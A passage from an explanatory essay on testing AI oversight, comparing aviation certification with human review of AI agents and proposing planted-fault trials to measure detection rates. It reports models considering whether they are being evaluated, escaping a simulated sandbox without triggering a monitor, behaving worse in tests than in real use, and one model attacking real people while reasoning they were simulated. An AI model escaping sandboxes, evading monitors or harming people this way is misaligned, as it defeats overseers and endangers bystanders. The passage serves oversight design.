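Aviation also has a regulator that approves the test plan and may attend the tests. Article 14 requires neither, so a company could test its best reviewers on obvious faults and publish the result. Lawmakers could correct this weakness in the rules without changing the test method. Until then, a hospital or bank that buys a system could ask the provider for the detection rate and how it was measured, or run its own trial. Even a regulator's presence isn't a complete safeguard, if Senate staff are right that pilots were coached in the MAX session of July 2019.

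### When the model suspects a test

Unlike the stabilizer on a 737, an AI model might behave differently because an engineer is watching. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a report on this and related problems. It concludes that several properties that allow people to monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute expected, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

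In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while an automated monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested the models with their safeguards turned off.

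A model that acts differently under test affects one part of the calculation more than the other:

harmful actions missed = harmful actions proposed × (1 − detection rate)

The number of harmful actions depends on the model, and a test may overestimate or underestimate it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately. OpenAI says models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing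 them.

The detection rate is a safer estimate because it depends on the reviewers. In a planted-fault trial, the evaluators write the harmful action themselves, as they would script a confederate pilot's mistake, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model suspects a test. In the worked example, if the agent really proposed 20 harmful actions a week instead of 10, reviewers would miss 12 instead of the estimated 6, but the company's 40% detection rate would still be correct.

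Scripted faults could give too high a detection rate, because a planted blunder may be easier to spot than an action that a capable model has disguised. Many reviewers also look closely only at what an automated monitor has flagged, so an action that the monitor misses reaches them as a silent failure, the kind that line pilots in the Shanghai simulator were slowest to notice. Some planted faults should therefore copy the actions that got past AISI's monitor, with no flag attached.

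Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software that they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Human reviewers may see the same behaviour in ordinary use, along with a plausible explanation of why nobody will be harmed.
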